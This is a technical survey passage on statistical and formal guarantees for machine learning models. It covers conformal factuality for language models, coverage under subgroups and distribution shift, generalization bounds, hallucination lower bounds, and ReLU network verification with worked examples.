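Nobody can list and score every possible answer to an open-ended question. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this problem by making an answer vaguer instead of enlarging a set of possible answers. The effect is the same because a vague statement is true whenever any more specific statement that implies it is true.

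In conformal factuality, a language model splits its answer into separate claims, and each claim receives a score. One way to score a claim is to generate five more answers to the same question and count how many repeat it. The system deletes the claims that score below a threshold and merges the rest. To set the threshold, people mark every claim in the calibration answers as true or false, and the developer finds the lowest threshold for each answer that would remove all its false claims. The value at the usual conformal rank among these thresholds is then used for new questions. At least a share $1-\alpha$ of the filtered answers should contain no false claim.

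Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on GPT-4 and graded by hand its answers to 50 questions from each of three collections. Only about 25 percent of the original biographies were free of false claims, and raising this to 80 percent required deleting about half of all claims. On questions people had typed into Google, roughly 75 percent of the original answers were error-free, and deleting a quarter of the claims raised this by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, deleting a tenth of the claims achieved a similar gain. When they repeatedly split the 50 questions into halves for calibration and testing, the result had a standard deviation of about 9 points, as expected with 25 calibration cases.

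Filtering can leave an answer that is true but misleading. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and requested more detail. The filtered answer described only the blues singer Sleepy John Estes, which would mislead anyone asking about one of the others.

Deleting claims does more damage to reasoning, where each step relies on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) uses a graph of which claims depend on which, so that the remaining steps still follow from each other. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice.

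Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, draw several whole answers instead of editing one, reject those whose combined score is too low, and pick from the rest, which always include "I don't know". They compared this method with deletion on the same mathematics collection, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Once the target reached 60 percent, deletion very often left solutions incomplete, whereas the solutions that the new method did return became more complete as the target rose. The result was less clear on biographies, where a language model acting as judge preferred the shortened answers when refusals counted against the new method.

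Refusals also weaken the guarantee for readers who do get an answer, because both methods count an empty answer as free of errors. Suppose a system meets a 90 percent target but refuses half of all questions. Up to 10 percent of all its replies may contain a false claim, and none of those are refusals, so up to 20 percent of its actual answers may contain one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that deleting claims left many answers empty or nearly empty at high targets, even though the models had a reference text containing the information they needed. They propose reporting how often an answer keeps at least one claim, and how often such answers are entirely true.

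Developers can also accept a weaker guarantee. *IntroConformal* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about images, limits the average share of false claims among those kept, so one error no longer makes a long answer count as wrong. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) aims for a set of sampled answers that includes at least one correct answer, which is useful if the user can recognise it. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) suggests using a stronger model, better scores or retrieved source texts to keep more claims without changing the target. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as language models rating their own confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

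### An average over people

The coverage guarantee applies only to the average over the whole population. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90 and 10 percent of a population. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for the larger group and never for the smaller one, overall coverage is 90 percent, which satisfies a 90 percent guarantee.

If the developer knows the groups, calibrating each one separately restores the intended error rate in both. The developer can also calibrate separately by true diagnosis, so that patients with cancer get their own error rate instead of sharing one with healthy patients. For language models, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for different groups of prompts. However, each group needs its own calibration data. A group that makes up a tenth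 of 999 cases has about 100, so its coverage may easily be several percentage points off.

A patient would prefer a guarantee about people exactly like them, but no method can give one in general while keeping the prediction sets informative. When inputs include continuous measurements, practically no two patients match exactly, so the calibration set contains no evidence about a new patient's exact combination of values. Using evidence from similar patients requires assuming that the model errs about equally often on similar inputs.

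Even a guarantee for every sizeable group requires larger prediction sets. To guarantee 90 percent coverage in any group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, a developer can aim for 99 percent coverage overall. Errors then affect 1 percent of people, which is at most a tenth of any such group even if all the errors fall within it. Barber and co-authors proved that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can do substantially better than this crude one.

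### When the data change

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If new cases are harder than the calibration cases, their scores tend to rank higher, and the threshold includes the right answer less often than guaranteed. In Chen and colleagues' tests of conformal factuality, the guarantee failed under distribution shift and when they added distracting material.

One repair is to weight the calibration cases unequally. Suppose a hospital calibrates a system on equal numbers of infants and adults, but 95 percent of its actual patients are adults. It can weight each adult by $0.95/0.5=1.9$ and each infant by $0.05/0.5=0.1$, and find the threshold from the weighted scores. This restores the guarantee if the hospital knows the new mix and if the relation between scan and diagnosis is unchanged within each age group. A new strain of a disease would violate the second condition. Weighting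 also makes the data less informative, since 1,000 calibration cases weighted this way are only about as informative as 550 equally weighted ones.

For gradual change, a developer can give recent cases more weight. Let $\tilde{w}_i$ be the weight of case $i$, scaled so that the weights of all cases, including the new one, add up to 1. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the total variation distance between the distributions of that case and the new one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Then coverage is at least

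$$1-\alpha-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde{w}_i\,\epsilon_i$$

With a target error rate of 10 percent and a weighted average distance of 0.02, coverage is at least 86 percent. Nobody knows these distances in advance, so the developer has to guess how fast the data is changing.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, doesn't require such a guess. After each case the system learns the right answer and adjusts its working error rate:

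$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it, and $\gamma$ is the size of the adjustment. With a 10 percent target and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which enlarges the next set, and a success raises it by 0.001. These changes balance at one miss in ten, so the long-run error rate approaches the target however the data change. However, the guarantee covers only the average over time, and the system corrects itself only after it has made mistakes. The method also needs the right answer soon after each prediction. Weather forecasters have it the next day, but the operator of a chatbot may never learn whether most of the chatbot's answers were true.

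A developer can thus give a valid guarantee for a model that nobody understands, but only by knowing a lot about the cases it will be used on. A hospital that reads scans from its own machines may know much of this, although *Science of Safe AI* points out that any new patient could be unlike the training data. A company that offers a general chatbot to the public knows far less, particularly about users who are searching for questions that make the chatbot fail. Understanding the model could lead to better scores, and so to smaller sets and fuller answers at the same error rate, but the guarantee would still depend on the data.

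## Bounds that learning theory puts on a model's errors

Safety tests and conformal prediction both need fresh examples that played no part in training. Learning theorists have tried to do without them by bounding a model's error on new inputs from its error on the training data. Training error alone is too optimistic, because training selects a model for doing well on exactly those examples. A generalization bound limits how far off it can be. In the general form that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, set out, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples:

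$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\text{gap}(n,\delta)$$

A model's true error is its average error over the distribution that supplied the training examples, so a bound on it is a claim about the average case. The gap between training error and true error depends partly on the model's complexity, which theorists have proposed many ways to measure.

### Why the classical bounds became vacuous

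Classical theory measured the complexity of the whole set of functions an architecture could represent. The best-known measure, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of examples that the architecture can fit under every possible labelling. If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of training examples $n$, a low training error is unlikely to be due to chance.

For deep networks, the bound on the gap between training error and error on new images is large. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors gave a random label to each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures of ten kinds of object. Ordinary networks still reached zero training error, but they could only guess on new images, for an error of 90 percent. With the correct labels, the same kind of network was wrong on roughly 10 to 15 percent of new images. A bound on the gap that depends only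 on the architecture and the number of training images $n$ is the same in both cases. It must be at least 90 points to cover the random labels, which makes it useless for the network trained on correct labels.

A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between error on the sample and true error for every network in a set at once. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that restricting the set to networks that gradient descent actually finds may not make such a bound useful. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions a point lay on, and it did well on new points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got nearly all of the moved points wrong, although a random draw would produce them as readily as the originals. So even a good network can fail almost completely on an ordinary-looking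 data set, and a uniform convergence bound in this case has to allow a gap of nearly 100 percent.

### A bound from the size of the compressed model

A more useful measure is the length, in bits, of the particular model that training produced. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the examples are independent. For a single model chosen before anyone saw the data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than $\epsilon$ to

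$$e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

Training chooses among many models, so they have to share the accepted risk $\delta$, like the 20 candidate versions tested on the same cases. Here there are too many candidates for equal shares, so a model whose compressed file is $K$ bits long gets the share $\delta\,2^{-K}$. As long as no file is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}=\delta\,2^{-K}$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

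$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The developer must fix the compression scheme before seeing the data, but may then train in any way at all.

For a model of 1 million bits (about 125 kilobytes), at 95 percent confidence, the bound on the gap between training error and true error is about 1.86 with 100,000 examples. That is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1. With a billion examples, the bound is about 0.02. A bound of 0.1 takes about 35 examples per bit, or roughly 550 per parameter for a model stored at 16 bits per parameter.

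This bound does distinguish the two networks in Zhang's experiment. A network that has memorised random labels for ten classes must store about 3.3 bits per example, so the bound on the gap is at least 1.07, however many examples there are. A network trained on real labels may be far more compressible, because pictures of the same kind of object have something in common.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Storing exact parameters wastes bits if nearby values would work equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, make use of this ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). They apply to a randomised model that draws its parameters from a distribution $Q$. Before seeing the data, the developer also chooses a reference distribution $P$, the prior. For losses between 0 and 1, the version that Bazinet and colleagues use limits the average true error under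 $Q$ to the average training error plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far training has moved $Q$ from $P$. If $Q$ puts all its probability on a single model, and $P$ gave that model probability $2^{-K}$, the divergence is $K\ln 2$ and the resulting bound is almost the same as the description-length bound.

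Suppose $P$ and $Q$ add the same amount of random noise to each of a network's million parameters, and training moves each parameter by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The divergence is $1{,}000{,}000\times 0.1^2/2=5{,}000$, and with 100,000 examples the gap is about 0.16. But the network must still work when the noise is ten times as large as the changes from training.

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed such a bound for networks with many more parameters than training examples. One of their networks had about 470,000 parameters and sorted 55,000 images of handwritten digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The bound on its error was 16.1 percent, and the error they measured on new images was 3.4 percent. When they trained on random labels, which contain no pattern that carries over to new images, the bound rose above 100 percent.

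### Which average a language-model bound controls

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is usually $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers call a bound on this loss vacuous if it is no lower than the loss from random guessing. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

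Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) obtained the first bounds below that level for pretrained language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They counted each document as one independent example because the tokens in a text depend on each other. The loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero, so they mixed a small share of random guessing into the model's predictions to cap it. They also made the model highly compressible by training only a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices expand into changes to the full set of parameters.

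Their bound limits the average loss per token within a document, averaged over new documents from the same source. But the compressed model it covers, which has 124 million parameters, performs too poorly to release. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture trained normally, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. For the normally trained model, the bound was 70.76 bits per token, far higher than the loss from random guessing.

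Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated each token, instead of each document, as a data point. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each step in a sequence to depend on earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they no longer needed extreme compression and could use public versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models stored at about two bits per parameter. The table compares the two kinds of bound, where "error" is how often the model's top choice is not the actual next token.

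| Model | Unit counted | Error at most | Bits per token at most | Bits per token when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, 124 million parameters | Document | 96.41% | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 type, 849 million parameters | Document | 96.51% | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | Token | 47.50% | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters | Token | 58.26% | 6.39 | 14.97 |

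The token bounds are much lower, but they apply to a different average. They keep every context in the data set, meaning the text before each token, and limit the model's average error if the source drew the next token again. They don't cover new contexts, which every user supplies. Lotfi and colleagues defend the bounds by pointing out that many contexts allow a wide range of continuations, so a model can't succeed by remembering the one it saw. They also estimated this average for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9 percent correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is evidence that the average tracks quality within one family of models, but it doesn't prove anything about new contexts.

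The larger LLaMA2 model has the worse error bound because of its size. At two bits per parameter, 70 billion parameters take 140 billion bits, which adds about 20 percentage points to the bound, compared with about 6 points for 7 billion parameters.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token bound by accounting for how much the loss varies. The main term of their gap is proportional to the model's size per token instead of to the square root of that ratio. In a typical case of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the gap is about 1.8 nats per token (2.6 bits), on top of a training loss of about 2 nats. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats. They evaluated the bound on the Pythia family of open models, leaving out the 12-billion-parameter version because it did not compress properly, and found that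 the bound improved as the models grew. The bound still covers only contexts from the training text, and Finzi and colleagues note that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more than this loss.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a network's complexity by the features active inside it instead of by its parameters. Its bounds are closer to guessing, at 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 for Google's Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97 for guessing. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous.

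### Bounds for unmodified and fine-tuned models

Most of these results apply to a compressed or randomised copy of a model, but a developer wants a guarantee for the model that users will get. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim to provide one for 30 image classifiers with up to 645 million parameters. They divide the possible inputs into 200 regions and use the distribution of training images across those regions to calculate the gap between training error and error on new inputs. For one large network, they report an error bound of 29.96 percent and a test error of 20.34 percent.

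The claim cannot be right as stated. For a given division into regions, the formula adds the same amount to every network's training error, about 26.5 percentage points in most of the reported cases, and it has no term for memorisation. A network that had perfectly memorised random labels would have no training error, so the formula would give it an error bound of about 27 percent even though it would be wrong on almost all new examples. The mistake appears to be in a step of the proof that treats the training examples as independent even once the trained model is known. Bazinet and colleagues make the milder objection that the bound is vacuous.

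Bazinet and colleagues use a simpler argument to bound the error of unmodified networks. They train a second, simpler model that does have a good bound, and measure how often the two models disagree on fresh inputs. The original can be wrong only where the simple model is wrong or where the two differ. If the simple model errs on at most 8 percent of inputs and they disagree on at most 3 percent, the original errs on at most 11 percent. The fresh inputs are easy to collect because they need no labels, but the bound is tight only if the simple model closely imitates the original. They tried the method on networks up to the size of GPT-2, which they used to classify product reviews.

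A developer who adapts an existing model can also count only the bits of the adaptation. The smallest adaptation is a prompt, the instructions placed before a user's question. A prompt of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 780 bits, which gives a gap of about 0.16 with 10,000 examples and 0.52 with 1,000. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors to get non-vacuous bounds from small data sets.

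Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this for Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. In the training they studied, the model attempts tasks and a program checks its answers. They first trained a "teacher" with no size restriction, then trained a "student" to imitate it using a very small number of adjustable values, and finally rounded each value to one of five levels. The bound still holds because it depends on the final update, not on the method used to find it. With about 450,000 mathematics problems, the main penalty was 7 to 8 percentage points, which by the formula above corresponds to an update of roughly a kilobyte at most.

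The bound gives a minimum for the share of new tasks that the student model solves, averaged over tasks from the training distribution and over the randomness in its answers. This share is much closer to what a user cares about than next-token loss. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. The student kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's performance. The original model adds no bits to the bound, but only if its developer fixed it independently of these tasks. That independence is hard to verify when the tasks come from public collections that may have been in the original model's training data.

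### Why a held-out test certifies more

Suppose the developer keeps back 10,000 labelled examples and tests the finished model on them once. The model didn't depend on these examples, so the term for its size disappears from the formula. At 95 percent confidence, the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times 10{,}000}}\approx 0.012$$

This holds for a model of any size, without compression. To reach the same gap from training data with an update of only 8,000 bits, Zhu and colleagues would need about 18.5 million tasks. A bound based on training data lets a developer reuse the data freely while choosing the model, whereas repeated tuning makes a test set unreliable. It also leaves every label available for training, but that usually matters when data are scarce, which is when these bounds are weakest.

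These bounds are more valuable for explaining why a model does well on new examples, which a test cannot do. Under the description-length bound, a model with a short description that fits far more data than it could store must have found regularities in that data. In line with this, the bound on next-token error became vacuous when Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens in each training sequence.

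The explanation is incomplete because it is still unclear why trained networks compress so well. Finzi and colleagues estimated from training curves that the information in a model grows more slowly than its training data, but they say this doesn't explain the compression. Simon and colleagues observe that newer theories of deep learning tend to aim for accurate predictions of average behaviour instead of rigorous worst-case bounds.

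### When the data change

All these bounds assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the data used to compute them. Zhu and colleagues state that theirs fail under distribution shift unless the developer has labelled examples from the new distribution. With such examples, the size penalty again disappears and the bound amounts to an ordinary held-out test.

No proof can remove this need for some assumption about the new inputs. If a model must label inputs "yes" or "no" and training covered only some of them, every way of labelling the remaining inputs has an opposite that also agrees with the training data. The model is wrong under one labelling on exactly the remaining inputs where it is right under the other. Every learning algorithm therefore has an error of 50 percent on inputs outside its training data, averaged over all possible labellings. This result is a simpler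 relative of the no-free-lunch theorem that Bach presents. Learning works because some labellings are more likely than others in real problems.

A theorem that Shai Ben-David and co-authors published in 2010 shows what an assumption about the new inputs must cover. It compares a source distribution $S$, where the developer has labels, with a target distribution $T$, where the model will work. For any model $h$ in a class of models,

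$$\mathrm{err}_T(h)\le \mathrm{err}_S(h)+d(S,T)+\lambda$$

Here $d(S,T)$ is the largest difference between source and target in how often two models in the class disagree. Developers can estimate it without labels. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source error and target error of any single model in the class. To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves this lowest sum. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where it disagrees with $h^*$ or where $h^*$ is wrong. The two models' disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus $d(S,T)$, and their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of the source errors of $h$ and $h^*$.

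Nobody can measure $\lambda$ from unlabelled data. Suppose two hospitals see identical scans, but one codes disease as 1 and the other codes it as 0. Then $d(S,T)$ is zero, yet a model that is perfect in the first hospital is always wrong in the second. Every model's error rates in the two hospitals add up to 1, so $\lambda=1$ and the bound is vacuous. A subtler change, such as a new definition of a disease, can also raise $\lambda$ without showing up in unlabelled data. Weighted conformal prediction can't detect such a change either.

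### Why a calibrated language model must make false statements

Learning theory can also prove that a model will make errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a lower bound on how often certain language models make false statements, even if all their training data are true. The bound applies to arbitrary facts that nobody can infer from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch.

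The argument starts with a method Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for estimating how much is missing from a sample. Suppose 1,000 training documents each state one fact, and 200 of these facts appear only once. If you remove a document at random, there is a 20 percent chance that its fact appears nowhere else. So the next document also has about a 20 percent chance of stating an unseen fact.

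A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain total probability make up about that share of real text. Such a model must give about 20 percent of its probability to unseen statements. Nothing in the data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones. For example, a person had one lunch but could have had thousands of others. Nearly all of the 20 percent therefore goes to falsehoods. The rate of false statements is at least the share of facts that appear once, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are small when there are many documents and many more falsehoods than truths.

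In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors generalised the result by comparing writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test made up half of true statements, drawn as often as they occur, and half of false ones, drawn evenly from a set of $|E|$ plausible errors. Use the language model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and let $e$ be the classifier's error rate. Then $2e$ is the sum of two quantities:

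- the share of true statements that it rejects. If the model is calibrated to within $c$ at this threshold, it generates rejected statements at least this often, minus $c$. Some of them may be true, but with $|V|$ true statements in all, each at a probability of no more than $1/|E|$, these account for at most $|V|/|E|$.
- the share of false statements that it accepts. The model generates each of these with a probability above $1/|E|$, so it generates them at least this often in total.

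Adding the two gives

$$\text{rate of false statements}\ge 2e-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-c$$

For a question about a birthday, with one right answer and 364 wrong ones, a classifier error of 10 percent means that the model's rate of false answers is at least 19.7 percent minus the calibration term $c$. The paper argues that $c$ is small after ordinary pretraining, because otherwise simply rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss. Later training that turns the model into an assistant can change its calibration, so the theorem doesn't determine the error rate of a released product.

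The theorem also doesn't make false statements inevitable. A program that answers from a list of verified facts and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes one. The theorem doesn't apply to this program because it isn't calibrated, since it replies "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text. Kalai and co-authors blame the persistence of confident errors partly on tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", which makes guessing always worthwhile. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model has more than a 75 percent chance of being right.

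By abstaining, a model can make far fewer errors while losing few correct answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model declined 1 percent of questions, answered 24 percent correctly and got 75 percent wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent, answered 22 percent correctly and got 26 percent wrong. It was still wrong on 54 percent of the questions it answered.

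## Proving a property for every input in a range

Neural network verification is used to prove worst-case claims, which hold for every input in a specified set. A bound on a model's average error doesn't rule out failure on an input that an attacker picks or on a rare combination of sensor readings. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet. It returns a proof that the condition holds for every input in the set, a counterexample (an input in the set that violates it), or "unknown", usually because it ran out of time. The developer needs the network's parameters and a specification precise enough for a computer, but no test data or assumption about the deployment distribution.

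For an image classifier, the set might be all pictures that differ from a given photograph by at most one brightness level in each colour value, and the condition might be that "stop sign" keeps the highest score. A proof of this would be an example of certified robustness. Testing every picture in the set is impossible, because even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and three choices for each give more than $10^{1465}$ pictures.

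### A worked example

Most of the networks that researchers verify are built from ReLUs. A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one input and two ReLUs:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

This network computes the absolute value of $x$, so for $x$ between −1 and 1 the output never exceeds 1. A verifier has to derive this bound from the formula.

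The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a range for each value from the ranges of the values before it. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum $y$ lies between 0 and 2. The bound $y\le 2$ is true but loose, because both ReLUs could equal 1 only if $x$ were both 1 and −1. If the specification requires $y\le 1.5$, the method returns "unknown".

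Linear relaxation keeps track of how each value depends on the input. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, its graph never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

Here this gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le (x+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le (1-x)/2$. When the verifier adds the two, $x$ cancels and leaves $y\le 1$, which is exact.

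Splitting the range at $x=0$ also works. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the first ReLU equals $x$ and the second is zero, so $y=x\le 1$. The same argument covers the other half, with the two ReLUs swapped. Every input lies in one of the halves, so the bound holds for the whole range.

Linear relaxation isn't always exact. Consider a function shaped like a tent, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to ½ at $x=½$, falls back to 0 at $x=1$, and is zero for negative $x$:

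$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$$

Suppose the specification is $f\le 0.6$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Because the second ReLU has a minus sign, the verifier needs a line below its graph, and any line $a(x-½)$ with a slope $a$ between 0 and 1 works. The best slope is ½, which gives only $f\le 0.75$. The verifier then splits the range at $x=0$. For $x\le 0$, $f$ is zero. For $x\ge 0$, the first ReLU is simply $x$, and a slope of 1 gives $f\le x-(x-½)=½$. Both bounds are below 0.6, which proves the specification.

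### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

The verifier α,β-CROWN, whose lead developers are at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, applies the same ideas to networks with millions of parameters. It won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the verifier's main parts in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

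1. Bound propagation replaces each undecided ReLU, meaning one whose input could be positive or negative, with a straight line above or below it. Working through the layers, the verifier arrives at a linear function of the network's inputs that bounds the output. The maximum of such a function over a box of inputs is easy to find, because each input can simply go to whichever end of its range gives the larger result.
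2. The "α" stands for adjustable slopes, like $a$ in the tent example. The verifier tunes them by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.
3. If the bound is still too loose, the verifier branches. It picks an undecided ReLU and treats the cases of positive and negative input separately. In each case that ReLU is exactly linear.
4. The "β" brings the condition for each case into the bound. In the case $x\ge 0$ of the first example, $y=x$, but if $x$ still ranges from −1 to 1 the lower bound on $y$ is −1. Since $\beta x$ can't be negative in this case, $y\ge x-\beta x$, and setting $\beta=1$ gives $y\ge 0$.

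The process ends when every case has a proof or when the verifier finds a counterexample. Most verifiers also search for counterexamples directly, because finding one quickly makes a long proof attempt unnecessary.

The advantage of linear bounds over interval arithmetic grows with network depth. Suppose a layer turns two values $a$ and $b$ into $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. Applying this layer twice returns the original values, but interval arithmetic widens the ranges by a factor of $\sqrt2$ each time, so after 20 layers they are 1,024 times too wide. Linear bounds stay exact here, and in a ReLU network they lose accuracy only at undecided ReLUs.

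Each split can double the number of cases, so 300 undecided ReLUs could produce up to $2^{300}$ cases, about $10^{90}$. The difficulty therefore depends less on the network's size than on how many ReLUs the chosen input range leaves undecided. The Relusplitter benchmark demonstrates this by rewriting networks to compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78 percent of the benchmark's problems, and the next best tool solved 35 percent.

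### Why the problem is hard in general

In 2017 Guy Katz and co-authors proved that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds.

Give each letter an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The clause "A or not B or C" becomes

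$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-x_A-(1-x_B)-x_C\big)$$

which is 1 if all three parts are false and 0 if at least one is true. Let the output $y_1$ be 1 minus the sum of these terms over all clauses. For inputs of 0 and 1, $y_1$ reaches 1 exactly when every clause holds. Values such as 0.5 could cheat, but the tent function excludes them, since between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. Let $y_2$ be the sum of one tent per letter. A verifier that can decide whether any input gives $y_1\ge 1$ and $y_2\le 0$ can then solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

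Anyone can check a proposed solution by running the network once. But nobody knows an algorithm that solves every such puzzle in a time that grows only moderately with the puzzle's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The same is therefore true of a verifier that settles every case that quickly.

The theorem concerns the hardest cases, so a particular network may be easier to check. The 2025 competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, half of them solvable, and three tools got all 100 right. Another, PyRAT, found a solution to all 50 solvable puzzles but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable. That difference is typical, because one input is enough to refute a property, while a proof has to cover every input in the range.

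### What Rice's theorem does and doesn't rule out

Computability theory seems to offer a stronger objection. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless every computable function has that property or none does.

This doesn't rule out verifying a fixed ReLU network. A network with $n$ ReLUs has at most $2^n$ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, and it is linear within each pattern. A verifier can check the patterns one by one and will eventually finish, though this could take longer than the age of the universe. Likewise, one pass through a language model with a limited context length has only finitely many possible inputs. In both cases, the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

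Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory and running time. Suppose an agent, a model that acts through software tools, can run any program and keep unlimited notes, and someone tells it to run a program $P$ and delete a certain file once $P$ finishes. A method that could decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever delete the file could also decide whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but they have far too many possible states for that limit to help.

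Even for unlimited agents, the theorem rules out only a method that works on all of them. If the operating system blocks every request to delete the file, proving that it does so is enough, whatever the agent computes. A time limit also makes the question decidable again, because an agent can do only finitely many things in its first thousand steps.

### Collision avoidance

Katz and co-authors tried their verifier on experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system was designed around a lookup table of about 2 gigabytes, which researchers compressed into 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. Each network's five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, the other aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs five scores, for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns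 to the left and right, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

Ten properties describe sensible behaviour in parts of the input range. One forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching fast. Another requires a strong right turn when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left. A third requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

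The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Early verifiers took from seconds to days per problem and never finished some of them. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

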